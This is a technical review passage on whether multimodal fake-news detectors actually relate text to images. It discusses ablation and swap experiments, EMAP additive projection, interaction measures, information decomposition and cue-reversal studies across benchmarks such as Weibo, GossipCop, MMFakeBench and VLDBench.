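Swapping the text lowers accuracy much more on Weibo than on GossipCop, mostly because the two datasets have different mixes of real and fake posts. If the ResNet-BERT detector's verdicts depended entirely on the text, giving each post the text of a random other post would lower accuracy to about 50% on Weibo, where half the posts are real. That is a loss of some 40 points. On GossipCop, most posts are real, so the swapped text would often still lead to the right label, and accuracy would fall only to about 70%, a loss of some 18 points. The actual losses were 37.0 points on Weibo and 14.6 on GossipCop, so the detector's verdicts depended almost entirely on the text in both datasets.

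Is a small loss from swapping pictures good or bad? It sounds like robustness. But the altered posts apparently kept their original labels, and a true post with someone else's photograph is often no longer true as a pair. A detector that checked the relation between the two would start calling such posts false, and the scoring would count each of those verdicts as a mistake. On Weibo it could lose up to half its accuracy that way. CAFE, whose design includes a measure of disagreement between text and image, lost 0.01 points. (Accuracy is a net figure, so some verdicts may have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out.)

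The point is weaker for GossipCop, where most images are photographs of individuals. Replacing the portrait in a story about a celebrity's divorce doesn't make the story false.

Wang and colleagues explain the imbalance by saying that a text covers the whole story while a picture shows one scene. That is plausible for long articles, but their description of the Weibo data suggests another explanation for that collection. The real posts come from the news agency Xinhua, and the false ones from the platform's service for exposing misinformation, so a text encoder that recognised agency prose would do very well without learning anything about particular claims.

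Their remedy is to divide the text into segments, have an image generator illustrate each one, and give the detector these pictures along with the original. This raised BMR's accuracy by 1.1 points on GossipCop, 1.2 on Weibo and 2.9 on Twitter, whereas blanking the original pictures had lowered it by only 0.1, 0.3 and 1.1 points. The comparison is loose, because the first set of figures involves separately trained detectors, but the generated pictures seem to have helped more than the real ones. They can't contain any evidence about the event, since the generator had only the text. It was also trained partly to produce pictures that predict the label. In a removal experiment, the effect of these pictures would still count as a genuine contribution from the images.

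### 675 detectors on three newer benchmarks

Sharma and Patil (2026), in *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?*, found that the image mattered more than the text. They trained every combination of five image encoders, five text encoders, three fusion methods and three simple classifiers on each of three benchmarks, producing 675 detectors. They tested each detector with both text and image, without the text, without the image, and on the two benchmarks it had not been trained on, for 3,375 experiments in all. The encoders stayed frozen, so only the classifiers learned from the labels.

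The benchmarks were MMFakeBench, the mixed collection of false texts, false images and mismatches; MiRAGeNews, which tests detection of AI-generated news; and VLDBench, which has 31,339 news articles with images. The main measure was macro-precision, which averages the share of "false" verdicts that are correct with the share of "true" verdicts that are correct.

| Benchmark | Intact | Points lost without image | Points lost without text |
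|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MMFakeBench | 73.2% | 9.6 | 6.6 |
| MiRAGeNews | 88.3% | 21.7 | 6.5 |
| VLDBench | 62.8% | 9.0 | 1.4 |
| All three | 74.8% | 13.4 | 4.8 |

Sharma and Patil removed the inputs only at test time, which can give misleading results. They tested detectors on MiRAGeNews that turn each input into a probability and combine the probabilities by logistic regression, a weighted sum with a cutoff. Without the image, the detectors' average macro-precision fell from 91.4% to 47.9%. But their AUROC, the chance that a random false pair gets a higher score than a random true one, fell only from 96.5% to 87.3%, so the text alone still ranked the pairs well. Removing the image's contribution shifted the scores, and the cutoff no longer suited them, presumably because too many pairs landed on the same side. Moving the cutoff would recover much of the loss.

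This doesn't account for the overall pattern, because the image also mattered more when measured by AUROC. Across all the detectors, AUROC fell by 12.1 points without the image and 3.9 without the text.

The transfer results are worse. The last column compares each score with those of the same kinds of detector trained on the target benchmark.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Macro-precision | Points lost |
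|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MMFakeBench | MiRAGeNews | 67.7% | 63.3% | 25.1 |
| MMFakeBench | VLDBench | 56.6% | 54.5% | 8.3 |
| MiRAGeNews | MMFakeBench | 69.3% | 62.6% | 10.6 |
| MiRAGeNews | VLDBench | 48.9% | 49.3% | 13.6 |
| VLDBench | MMFakeBench | 54.7% | 52.6% | 20.5 |
| VLDBench | MiRAGeNews | 53.1% | 52.0% | 36.3 |

The loss is only 8.3 points because detectors trained on VLDBench already perform poorly on it. All four transfers to or from VLDBench produced AUROCs within seven points of 50%, the level expected from random guessing. The two transfers between MMFakeBench and MiRAGeNews did somewhat better, perhaps because both datasets contain AI-generated images and a cue learned from one is still somewhat useful on the other.

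These figures are strong evidence that the detectors had not learned to recognise falsehood in general. They are weaker evidence that the detectors relied on shortcuts, because "false" means different things across the three collections. Someone who was excellent at spotting AI-generated news would also do badly on a benchmark where the false items are misleading articles with ordinary photographs.

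### Why the dominant input changes

The most direct conflict between these studies concerns the VMU-Twitter images. Papadopoulos and colleagues got their best score from the pictures alone, while Wang and colleagues found that swapping the pictures lowered scores by only one to four points. Both results can be right, because a picture can predict the label well for a detector trained on pictures and still contribute little to a detector that has learned to rely on something else. Wang and colleagues' detectors were also weak on this dataset. They scored about 66%, where always answering "false" would score 57%, so they had evidently not learned whatever brought the image-only detector to 83.7%.

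Much of the remaining variation comes from how each dataset's makers got their false examples. The image predicts the label if they collected edited pictures, and the text predicts it if they took true posts from a news agency and false ones from social media. If they made false examples by mismatching genuine captions and photographs, neither the text nor the image alone predicts the label well.

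Even within one dataset, the weight a detector gives to text and image varies somewhat with the kind of falsehood. In *Interpreting Multimodal Fake News Detection Models*, Saad Eldien, Gomaa and colleagues (2026) built a detector for Fakeddit that gives each post's text and image weights that add up to 1. The text's average weight was 0.57 to 0.62 for satire, misleading content, false connections and imposter content. For manipulated content, the image had slightly more weight than the text, at 0.51. It makes sense for the image to get more weight there, but the differences are modest, and the weights don't measure how much the verdict would change if the text or image were removed.

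The effect of removing the text or the image also depends on the detector's design. Sharma and Patil kept only the first 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each text. That covers at most a few sentences of a VLDBench article, which may be why removing the text lowered performance so little there. Wang and colleagues allowed 128 tokens and trained the text encoder on the task. A finding that "the image matters more" therefore applies to a particular detector on a particular dataset.

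### Large losses without any checking

The experiments on MiRAGeNews include a detector that relies heavily on the image and cannot possibly compare it with the text. It is a logistic regression on the two vectors joined end to end. With $\phi(T)$ and $\psi(I)$ again standing for the encoded text and image, its score before the cutoff is

$$s(T, I) = w_T \cdot \phi(T) + w_I \cdot \psi(I) + b$$

where $w_T$ and $w_I$ are lists of learned weights and $b$ is a constant. This is an additive model, one number for the text plus one for the image. Exchanging caption $T$ for caption $T'$ changes the score by

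$$s(T', I) - s(T, I) = w_T \cdot \big(\phi(T') - \phi(T)\big)$$

and the image doesn't appear on the right-hand side. A new caption therefore raises or lowers the score by the same amount whether it describes the picture perfectly or contradicts it.

Sharma and Patil found that additive detectors averaged 91.6% accuracy on MiRAGeNews and lost 29.7 points without the image. XGBoost, a decision-tree classifier that can use combinations of text and image features, scored slightly lower on the same vectors, at 89.7%. So the additive detectors needed the image even though they never related it to the claim. They probably used the synthetic look of the pictures, since MiRAGeNews is a benchmark of AI-generated news.

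Whether a picture is synthetic and whether a claim is true are separate questions, although a synthetic picture can be a reason to doubt a post that presents it as a photograph. In *Fact or Fake?*, Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues (2026) tested how far answering one question helps answer the other by running existing deepfake detectors, which look for traces of editing or generation, on MMFakeBench. The detectors' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.26 to 0.53. These scores are unsurprising because false images make up only a tenth of the pairs in the collection.

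When Sagar and colleagues passed the deepfake detectors' outputs to a fact-checking system that searches for evidence, its F1 fell by 0.04 to 0.08 across the study's two benchmarks, from about 0.81 without them. They attribute the drop to the assumption that an authentic picture makes a claim more credible. The photograph in the Kursk post shows that this assumption is unsafe.

Dataset builders can break the link between synthetic content and falsehood before anyone runs these experiments. *Rethinking Multimodal Fake News Detection in the Generative AI Era* (2026) describes Weibo26, a dataset in which both real and fake news include AI-generated pictures with human-written text and AI-generated text with original pictures. If a detector does worse on Weibo26 when the images are removed, losing the synthetic look alone can't explain the drop, although losing some other cue in the pictures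 could.

### When the verdict should stay, and when it should change

A detector that checks claims may lose little performance when the text or image is removed or swapped. *Unveiling Modality Bias* (2025) gives the example of a post with the text "Adolf Hitler comes back to life". No picture could make that true, so a competent fact-checker would reject it with the original image, a blank one or an unrelated photograph. Many falsehoods in COSMOS and VMU-Twitter lie in the text or the image alone, so a detector could ignore the other input on those items and still be checking the claim. The average loss over a whole dataset mixes these items with ones where the picture is essential.

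For other posts, the correct verdict changes when part of the post is missing. Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling and Regulating Modality Heads for Fake News Detection under Missing Modality*, criticise earlier work for keeping the original label in such cases. They evaluated detectors with a separate label for the remaining content. The proportion of fake items differs greatly between their two test sets.

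| Test set | Text and image together | Text alone | Image alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FineFake | 56% fake | 28% fake | 22% fake |
| MDSM | 49% fake | 24% fake | 40% fake |

Some items lack a usable label in one or more columns, so the columns don't cover exactly the same posts. Still, many of the fake pairs evidently contain a text or an image that has nothing wrong with it on its own.

Removing the photograph from the Kursk post, for example, leaves only the true statement about the collapse in Kursk. A detector that checked the claim would then change its verdict from "false" to "true", and a tester who kept the original label would count the change as an error. A detector that had responded to "Oh no!" would answer "false" both times, and the tester would mark both answers correct.

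## Measuring whether text and image are used together

Removing an input shows whether a detector relies on it, but a detector can rely on both text and image without comparing them. The additive detectors, for example, never compare the two, yet they lost 29.7 points without the image. To test for comparison, a researcher has to keep every caption and picture and change only how they are paired.

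### Four pairs that an additive model cannot sort

The smallest experiment of this kind uses a matched set of two images and two captions, with each caption true of only one image, and tests the detector on all four pairings, two true and two false. For example, the images could be the photographs of the collapsed bridges in Murmansk and Chile, with one caption giving the correct location for each.

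Write an additive model's score as $f(I,C) = h(I) + g(C)$, with a higher score meaning "more likely false". Then

$$f(I_1,C_1) + f(I_2,C_2) = f(I_1,C_2) + f(I_2,C_1)$$

because both sides equal $h(I_1)+h(I_2)+g(C_1)+g(C_2)$. To sort all four pairs correctly, the model would have to put both true pairs below some threshold $\tau$ and both false pairs above it. The left side would then be less than $2\tau$ and the right side more than $2\tau$, so they couldn't be equal. An additive model therefore gets at most three of the four right, however good its encoders are and however long it trains. Turning the output into a probability doesn't help, since that leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

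A model that adds separate scores for the caption and the image can get three of the four pairs right. For example, it might give 0 to the Murmansk caption and photograph and 1 to the Chilean ones. The true Murmansk pair then scores 0, the two false pairs score 1, and the true Chilean pair scores 2. If the model labels pairs above 0.5 as false, its only mistake is the true Chilean pair. It scores 75% simply by labelling anything from Chile false. A model with only the caption or only the image gets half right, because each caption and each image appears in one true pair and one false pair. On a test made of such sets, a score above 50% shows that the detector uses both inputs, but only a score above 75% shows that it relates them to each other.

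Testing whether a model uses text and image together requires all four pairings of two captions with two images. VERITE has only three pairs about the Murmansk bridge. A model that scores the caption and image separately and adds the scores can sort all three by giving high falsehood scores to the caption that says 2022 and to the Chilean photograph.

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, give a more general version of this result. If the text and image each have one yes-or-no feature, there are 16 possible rules for labelling the pairs, and an additive model can fit 14 of them. It can't fit "false if the features differ", which is the rule for a matched set of four, or "false if they match". With three features each for text and image, Hessel and Lee sampled more than five million random rules and found none that an additive model could fit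 perfectly.

### Replacing a detector with its nearest additive model

Many detectors have attention layers or other components that could compare text with image. Whether a trained detector gains anything from that ability is a separate question, and Hessel and Lee devised a method to answer it, called EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive function projection). A tester runs the detector on every caption with every image in the test set, including all the mismatched pairs, and then replaces its score for each real pair with

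$$\hat f(I_i,C_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(I_j,C_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(I_i,C_j) - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j,k} f(I_j,C_k)$$

The first term is the caption's average score across all the images, and the second is the image's average score across all the captions. The third is the overall average, which the first two terms would otherwise count twice. (One equation in the paper has a plus sign before the third term, but the algorithm and the worked example subtract it.) Hessel and Lee prove that no additive model has a lower squared error against the original scores over all $N^2$ pairings.

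Their worked example has three texts and three images. The real pairs lie on the diagonal, and a positive score means "yes".

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Text 1 | **−1.3** | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.40 |
| Text 2 | 0.8 | **3.0** | 1.1 | 1.63 |
| Text 3 | 1.1 | −0.1 | **0.7** | 0.57 |
| Average | 0.20 | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

For text 1 with image 1, the projection is −0.40 + 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.8. The other two real pairs get 2.1 and 0.5. All three scores keep their sign, so the labels and the accuracy stay the same.

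Yet the original model isn't additive. It gives text 3 with image 2 a score of −0.1, while the additive formula gives that pair 1.03, which reverses the label. The accuracy comparison doesn't show this difference because it covers only the pairs in the dataset. A model that loses no accuracy under EMAP may therefore still relate text to image, but doing so didn't improve its accuracy on that test.

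If a detector sorts a matched set of four perfectly, scoring each true pair −1 and each false pair +1, the scores for each caption average 0, as do the scores for each image. All four projected scores are therefore 0, and no threshold can separate the true pairs from the false ones.

Hessel and Lee found the same in larger tests that require interaction. They trained a neural network to judge whether two hidden vectors pointed broadly the same way, and EMAP cut its accuracy from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to guessing. They also tested LXMERT, a network with attention between text and image, on two sets of questions about pictures, both balanced to discourage answering from the text or image alone. EMAP cut its accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5% on one set and from 60.3% to 41.0% on the other.

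The results were different on seven tasks that nobody had balanced, such as predicting the sentiment of tweets or the popularity of Reddit posts. On six of them, the best model lost at most 0.2 points when projected. In one of the sentiment tasks, a model able to use interactions scored 80.9%, its projection 80.7%, and a purely additive model 76.1%. Nearly all of the first model's advantage over the additive one therefore came from better separate scores for text and image. Comparing a simple model with a more powerful one can thus be misleading about how much is gained by combining text with image.

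None of the seven tasks was fake-news detection, but most benchmarks in that field also come from collected posts. If a fake-news detector lost no accuracy under EMAP, an additive model could match it on that benchmark, so its score would not be evidence that it compares captions with pictures. The task itself might still require that comparison. Hessel and Lee suggest that models may need more data to learn interactions between text and image, and point out that a model that did well without interactions can often fail on valid new examples.

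### Scoring the cooperation between inputs

A cheaper measure needs only four accuracies. Hu, Li and Zhou (2022), in *SHAPE*, define the cooperation between text and image as

$$V(\text{both}) - V(\text{text}) - V(\text{image}) + V(\text{neither})$$

where $V$ is the model's accuracy with those inputs, and $V(\text{neither})$ is the accuracy of always giving the most common label. Strictly, the first three accuracies should come from one model, with the missing input blanked out. But the formula also gives a rough idea of what the separately trained baselines of Papadopoulos and colleagues achieved. For NewsCLIPpings, the result is 84.3 − 50.0 − 53.7 + 50.0, or about +31 points. For VMU-Twitter it is 79.7 − 74.7 − 83.7 + 57, or about −22. A negative value means that text and image mostly duplicate each other's help.

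Because the formula uses accuracy, it can give a positive cooperation score even when the model doesn't combine text and image interactively. The additive model that rated everything from Chile as more likely to be false is 75% accurate with both inputs and 50% accurate in the other three conditions, so its cooperation score is +25. This result comes from applying a threshold to the model's output, which is only the sum of separate contributions from text and image.

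InterSHAP, introduced by Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models* (2024), avoids the problem by calculating a similar difference from the model's output, and it needs no labels. It gives the percentage of the model's behaviour that comes from interaction between modalities, which is zero for a model that only adds together separate contributions from each modality. The percentage can be small even in models designed to encourage interaction. In *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), a training method meant to encourage interaction raised the percentage from 5.78% to 7.32% on a humour dataset and from 1.34% to 2.54% on medical data.

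### Three measures for individual posts

Dataset averages mix posts that need both text and image with posts that don't, so *Unveiling Modality Bias* tries to classify individual posts from Fakeddit and MMFakeBench as text-biased, image-biased or balanced. It uses a majority vote of three measures.

The first measure, modality benefit, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. A correct verdict from one input is worth 1, a correct verdict from both is worth 2, and a wrong verdict is worth 0. The text's share is its average contribution over the two orders in which the inputs could arrive:

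$$\phi_{\text{text}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[V(\text{text}) - V(\text{neither}) + V(\text{both}) - V(\text{image})\big]$$

Here $V(\text{neither})$ is 0, and the formula for the image is the same with text and image swapped. Suppose the text-only detector and the detector with both inputs are right, but the image-only detector is wrong. The text gets ½(1 − 0 + 2 − 0) = 1.5 and the image gets ½(0 − 0 + 2 − 1) = 0.5, so the post counts as text-biased.

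| Correct detectors | Text's share | Image's share | Classification |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Text-only and pair | 1.5 | 0.5 | text-biased |
| Image-only and pair | 0.5 | 1.5 | image-biased |
| All three | 1 | 1 | balanced |
| Pair only | 1 | 1 | balanced |
| None | 0 | 0 | balanced |

The third and fourth rows are opposites. In one, either input is enough, and in the other, neither is. The measure calls both balanced.

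The problem goes deeper than these two rows. Subtracting the image's share from the text's leaves

$$\phi_{\text{text}} - \phi_{\text{image}} = V(\text{text}) - V(\text{image})$$

The term for both inputs cancels out. Only which share is larger matters, so the verdict of the detector with both inputs never affects the classification.

The second measure, modality flow, tracks attention inside a vision-language model, MiniCPM-V 2.6. It scores each piece of text and each image patch by multiplying the attention it receives from the output position by how strongly the training loss changes with that attention. The researchers add up the scores separately for text and image, and call a post balanced if the two shares differ by less than 0.25. They chose this cutoff using 20 posts labelled by the first author.

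The flow measure classified 52% of Fakeddit as balanced and 35% as text-biased when flow was summed, but 99% as text-biased when it was averaged, because an image has many patches and most of them are background. There may be good reasons to prefer the sum, but a result that changes this much is a weak basis for saying what a detector relies on. Even equal shares wouldn't show that a detector compares the text with the image, since it could attend to both and just add their contributions.

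The third measure, causal effect, divides the image into its main object and the rest, and the text into its key words and the rest. It then estimates how much each part affects the verdict directly and how much it does so through the combination of text and image. For the key words $w$, with $f$ now standing for the combined information and an asterisk for a blank, the two effects are

$$\text{direct} = O_{w,f^*} - O_{w^*,f^*}, \qquad \text{through the combination} = O_{w,f} - O_{w,f^*}$$

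where $O$ is the output. If the largest effect runs through the combination, the post counts as balanced. But the researchers calculate $O$ by adding the outputs of separate detectors, so the second effect is just the change in the image-text detector's output when blanks replace its real input. An additive detector's output would change too.

Three graduate students rated 300 posts from each dataset to test whether the measures matched human judgement. They scored each post from 0 to 5 on how far the image alone, the text alone, or only the two together allowed a prediction. The raters agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.80 and 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They judged that 75% of the Fakeddit posts and 74% of the MMFakeBench posts needed both image and text.

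| Method | Agreement on Fakeddit | Agreement on MMFakeBench |
|---|---:|---:|
| Modality benefit | 71.67% | 48.67% |
| Modality flow | 65.67% | 50.33% |
| Causal effect | 64.67% | 68.33% |
| Vote of the three | 79.33% | 83.33% |
| Always "balanced" | about 75% | 73.67% |

No single measure beats the constant answer in the last row, which involves no measurement. The vote does, but its lead depends on which detectors it uses. When the researchers replaced one of the three smaller detectors at a time, agreement on MMFakeBench fell to between 60.00% and 71.67%, below the constant answer.

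The vote does seem to find some posts where the text matters more than the image. Among MMFakeBench posts labelled text-biased by the vote, masking 60% of the text lowered a detector's accuracy by 28.57 points, while masking 60% of the image lowered it by only 6.12. But the vote can't establish that a detector compares text with image on the other posts.

The human ratings may be more informative than the measures. The raters put only 10% of Fakeddit posts in the text-alone group, yet the study's text-only detectors scored about 89% on Fakeddit. A detector that judged that 10% correctly and gave every other post the most common label would score about 65%. This estimate is rough, because a post that mostly needs both text and image may still contain clues in its text. Even so, much of the 24-point difference probably comes from cues that reveal which forum a post came from. The forum determines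 the label, but a person judging the claim wouldn't use those cues.

On MMFakeBench, the researchers also fine-tuned large models as single-input detectors, and both the text-only and the image-only model scored 100% on 400 validation pairs. Checking claims against evidence can't explain these scores, because in 30% of the collection the falsehood is a mismatch between text and image, and a mismatched caption can be true in itself. Either the texts and images carry traces of how the dataset's makers produced them, or something went wrong in the experiment, such as an overlap between training and validation data. Because every detector was right every time, the modality-benefit measure classified every post as balanced.

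*MSCR* (2026), a study of models for sound and video, keeps the opposite cases apart by reporting how often the combined model is right when both single-input models are right, when only one is, and when neither is. The last group is the most interesting, but an additive model can succeed there too, because two hints that are each too weak to cross the threshold may cross it together.

### Separating duplicated from joint information

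Partial information decomposition tries to separate these cases in principle. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, apply it to datasets and to trained models. It starts with mutual information, which is how much knowing the inputs reduces uncertainty about the label, in bits. One bit settles a yes-or-no question with even odds. The decomposition splits the total into four parts:

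$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$

$X_1$ and $X_2$ are the image and the text, and $Y$ is the label. Redundancy $R$ is information that either input provides. $U_1$ and $U_2$ are unique to one input. Synergy $S$ is available only from the two together. Liang and colleagues calculate it as a difference between two amounts of information about the label:

$$S = I_{\text{real}} - I_{\text{least}}$$

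$I_{\text{real}}$ is the information that text and image together give about the label in the real dataset. $I_{\text{least}}$ is the minimum they give across all possible datasets in which text alone and image alone each relate to the label exactly as in the real one, but text and images may be paired differently. Synergy is the difference, $I_{\text{real}} - I_{\text{least}}$.

In a matched set of four, each caption and each image is in a true pair half the time. An imaginary dataset with labels assigned by coin toss would also meet this condition, and its inputs would carry no information about the label, so the minimum is 0. In the real set, the caption and image together determine the label, which gives 1 bit of information, all of it synergy. If the caption and the image each determined the label on their own, the minimum would be 1 bit, with no synergy and 1 bit of redundancy. The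 Shapley rule gave these two cases the same result.

But synergy differs slightly from the interaction that an additive model lacks. Suppose a dataset labels a post false only if its wording is alarmist and its image looks synthetic, and each feature occurs independently in half the posts. Liang and colleagues report 0.5 bits of synergy and 0.31 bits of redundancy for a rule of this form. An additive model can still follow the rule perfectly by giving one point for each feature and labelling a post false only if it scores two.

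Estimating synergy from real data is also hard. Liang and colleagues built an artificial dataset with 0.56 bits of synergy and nothing else, and their two estimators gave only 0.14 and 0.15 bits, along with some redundancy that wasn't there. Synergy was still the largest part, so the estimators may be better for identifying which kind of information dominates than for measuring how much there is.

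The estimates agree with other evidence in clear cases. On VQA 2.0, one of the balanced sets of picture questions on which EMAP reduced LXMERT's performance, synergy made up 75% of the information, and human raters also rated synergy highest. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) applied the method to 26 open models on four question-answering benchmarks. On two of them, models with more synergy lost more accuracy when the researchers removed the image (rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.74). The correlations were weaker, at 0.46 and 0.40, on the other two, which depended more on knowledge from the text side. None of these benchmarks concerns misinformation.

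Xiu and colleagues calculated synergy from the models' predictions, without the correct answers, so it measures how a model behaves, not whether it is right. A detector that labelled every matching pair false and every mismatched pair true would get all four pairs of a matched set wrong, but its predictions would still have a full bit of synergy.

### A similarity score is also an interaction

Suppose two images each have a caption that is true only of its own image. A detector that checks captions against images must accept both pairs and reject both when the captions are swapped. An additive model, which sums separate scores for the text and the image, can't do this. This kind of check therefore requires interaction between text and image, though rejecting a falsehood in the text alone does not.

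Interaction isn't sufficient, however. The cosine similarity between a caption's vector and an image's vector multiplies the two together, so it is an interaction by any of these definitions. The artificial task in which EMAP cut accuracy from 99.0% to 53.8% was a test of whether two vectors were similar. Some fake-news detectors include such a comparison. *IMEX-FND* (2026), for example, describes SAFE as estimating the inconsistency between text and image from their similarity.

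A matched set might contain a photograph of a flood, a photograph of a football match and a true caption for each, with each photograph paired with both captions. The similarity between image and caption would be high for the two true pairs and low for the two false ones. A detector that used only this similarity would label all four pairs correctly, fall to chance under EMAP and show a full bit of synergy.

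If the photographs instead showed two collapsed railway bridges, one in Murmansk in June 2020 and one in Kursk in May 2022, each again with a true caption, all four similarities would probably be high. Every pairing would join a collapsed railway bridge with a caption about one. The same detector, with its interaction unchanged, could no longer tell which pairs were true. *MOMENTA* (2026) makes the general point that text and image can agree and still misrepresent the event.

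An interaction can be a shortcut unrelated to what the picture shows. Suppose a dataset's makers create every false pair by joining a caption from one newspaper to a photograph from another. A detector could learn each paper's writing and photographic styles, and label a pair false whenever the two styles belong to different papers. Neither the caption nor the image alone would reveal the label, and the detector would correctly sort every matched set built this way. It would also accept a false caption from the same newspaper as the photograph.

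## Reversing the link between a cue and the label

A detector that matched newspaper styles would start failing once the false pairs came from a single newspaper. Reversal experiments turn this into a method. A researcher trains a detector on data where a cue goes with falsehood, then tests it on data where the same cue goes with truth. With tone as the cue, the items divide like this:

| | False items | True items |
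|---|---|---|
| Negative tone | training | test |
| Positive tone | test | training |

A detector that labels items by their tone gets every test item wrong, much as the hypothetical wording-based classifier did when its cue was reversed. The reversal doesn't lower the accuracy of a detector that ignores tone. A low score on another benchmark is harder to explain, because other things differ besides the cues.

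The reversed design leaves much of the data unused, and a small training set can lower accuracy by itself. The experiment therefore needs a second detector, trained on the same number of randomly chosen items and evaluated on the same test set.

Researchers in visual question answering used a similar design earlier. According to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of multimodal tests, the VQA-CP benchmark flips the distribution of question-answer pairs between training and test to expose models that answer from the question without using the picture.

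### Cues that the datasets already contain

In 2025, Wan and colleagues applied the design to seven text-only detectors and 16 datasets. Their cues were sentiment, style (subjective or neutral), topic, and perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. Software annotated every item for each cue, and the researchers selected items so that the link between cue and label in training was reversed in the test.

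These are some of the results for DeBERTa, a text encoder that they kept frozen and topped with a small trained classifier:

| Dataset | Cue | Test items | Random training | Reversed training |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Streaming-Misinfo | style | 92 | 97.8% | 14.1% |
| Pheme | sentiment | 29 | 89.7% | 31.0% |
| GossipCop | perplexity | 43 | 79.1% | 25.6% |
| Tianchi | topic | 57 | 80.7% | 35.1% |
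| AntiVax | sentiment | 51 | 96.1% | 90.2% |
| Kaggle2 | topic | 77 | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| GossipCop | sentiment | 21 | 47.6% | 57.1% |
| MultiLingual | style | 27 | 63.0% | 92.6% |

Across all the datasets and cues, accuracy fell in 47 of the 63 comparisons where the change could be calculated, stayed the same in nine and rose in seven. A detector whose score held steady, as on Kaggle2, may have relied on another cue that the reversal didn't change, so a steady score isn't evidence that the detector checks claims.

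The individual figures are unreliable because the test sets contain between 2 and 92 items and Wan and colleagues report the best of five runs. For example, reversing style raised DeBERTa's accuracy from 50% to 100% on COCO, a collection of tweets about COVID-19 conspiracy theories, but this means only that it got two items right instead of one.

Some of these small tests probably also contain far more of one label than the other, so a detector that simply answers "true" more often can score very low without having learned the cue. After random training, DeBERTa scored 97.8% on the Streaming-Misinfo style items but only 61.5% on that dataset's ordinary test, which has about as many true statements as false ones. Mistral, a language model the researchers prompted without training, scored 43.0% on GossipCop's ordinary test and between 2.5% and 9.5% on its four reversal tests, though it can't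 have learned a reversed cue from training data it never received. The comparison with random training doesn't fully solve this problem, since the two training sets may also differ in their share of false items.

### Cues added by rewriting

A second set of experiments avoids most of these problems. Wan and colleagues had a small language model, Llama 3 8B, rewrite every text in opposing ways: positive or negative in sentiment, formal or informal in tone, simple or complex in word choice. For example, one text claims that a shark was on a freeway in Houston. This is a delightful surprise in the positive version and disgusting in the negative one.

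Every item exists in both versions, so the researchers could attach either version to either label. They kept the ordinary training and test items, usually about 200 for the test, and averaged the results over every way of pairing versions with labels. The figures below are average accuracies over the 16 datasets. CATCH is one of three detectors in the study that were designed to resist misleading correlations.

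| Reversed cue | BERT | DeBERTa | CATCH | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (original texts) | 78.1% | 80.2% | 78.2% | 53.9% | 58.8% |
| Sentiment | 9.1% | 19.2% | 17.0% | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| Tone | 8.8% | 6.7% | 14.9% | 54.3% | 56.4% |
| Word choice | 7.0% | 6.4% | 16.1% | 54.3% | 56.9% |
| Type of rewriting | 17.3% | 11.2% | 16.9% | 52.6% | 54.8% |
| Author's age | 73.4% | 74.6% | 73.1% | 54.5% | 53.8% |
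| Author's gender | 74.3% | 74.0% | 74.6% | 53.0% | 53.6% |

For "type of rewriting", the model paraphrased the text, made it more convincing or turned it into a news story. Nobody chose a tone or vocabulary to go with each label, but the trained detectors still learned to recognise which instruction had produced a text, and DeBERTa's accuracy fell to 11.2%. The same problem could affect any dataset whose true and false items are generated with different prompts.

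A score of 6% is much more informative than a score of 50%. Suppose that a detector follows the cue in a share $c$ of its verdicts and is right in a share $a$ of the others. Since following a reversed cue always gives the wrong answer, its accuracy on the reversed test is

$$A = (1-c)\,a$$

An accuracy of 50% could come from a detector that never uses the cue and guesses every time ($c=0$, $a=0.5$), or from one that uses the cue half the time and is otherwise always right ($c=0.5$, $a=1$). Unfamiliar wording could also push a detector to 50% by leaving it with nothing it can use. But DeBERTa's accuracy of 6.4% requires $c$ to be about 87% if the remaining verdicts are guesses and 94% if they are all correct. Reversing every verdict would give 93.6% accuracy, so the verdicts must depend on something closely associated with the label, and the researchers had reversed the word choice.

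(This reasoning needs a test with roughly equal numbers of true and false items. On a test with only false items, a detector that always answers "true" scores 0% without using any information at all, which is why the low scores on naturally occurring cues are less convincing.)

Other results support the same explanation. When Wan and colleagues trained and tested detectors on rewritten texts without reversing the link between cue and label, accuracy changed only slightly, so the rewriting alone did not cause the collapse. Rewrites meant to imitate a young or old, male or female author served as an unplanned control. Human judges could rarely tell the versions apart, so the detectors had almost no cue to learn, and their accuracy fell by only a few points. After training on fake-news labels with sentiment as the cue, DeBERTa also became up to 26.7% more accurate at classifying sentiment on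 two unrelated datasets, although it had been given no sentiment labels.

The rewriting may have changed some of the claims. Three judges compared 100 texts with their rewritten versions and 100 texts with random others, and decided whether each pair described the same fact. Their average accuracy was 91.2%. Random pairs are easy to reject, and if the judges got all of those right, they recognised only about 82% of the rewritten texts as stating the same fact. Changes on that scale could not explain the fall in detection accuracy from 80% to 6%.

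A more important limitation is that the cue predicts the label perfectly in the training data. Real datasets are rarely so extreme. Wan and colleagues found that true and false items were broadly similar in sentiment, style, topic and perplexity in most of their collections, although in one, 306 false items but only 41 true ones had a neutral style. On AntiVax, a set of tweets about vaccines, DeBERTa's accuracy rose sharply as the researchers gave more of the training items the same pairing of cue and label as the test items. The experiments show that these detectors rely almost entirely on an easy cue when it reliably predicts the label in training, but they don't show how much the detectors rely on cues after training on an ordinary dataset.

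### Stable scores from prompted models

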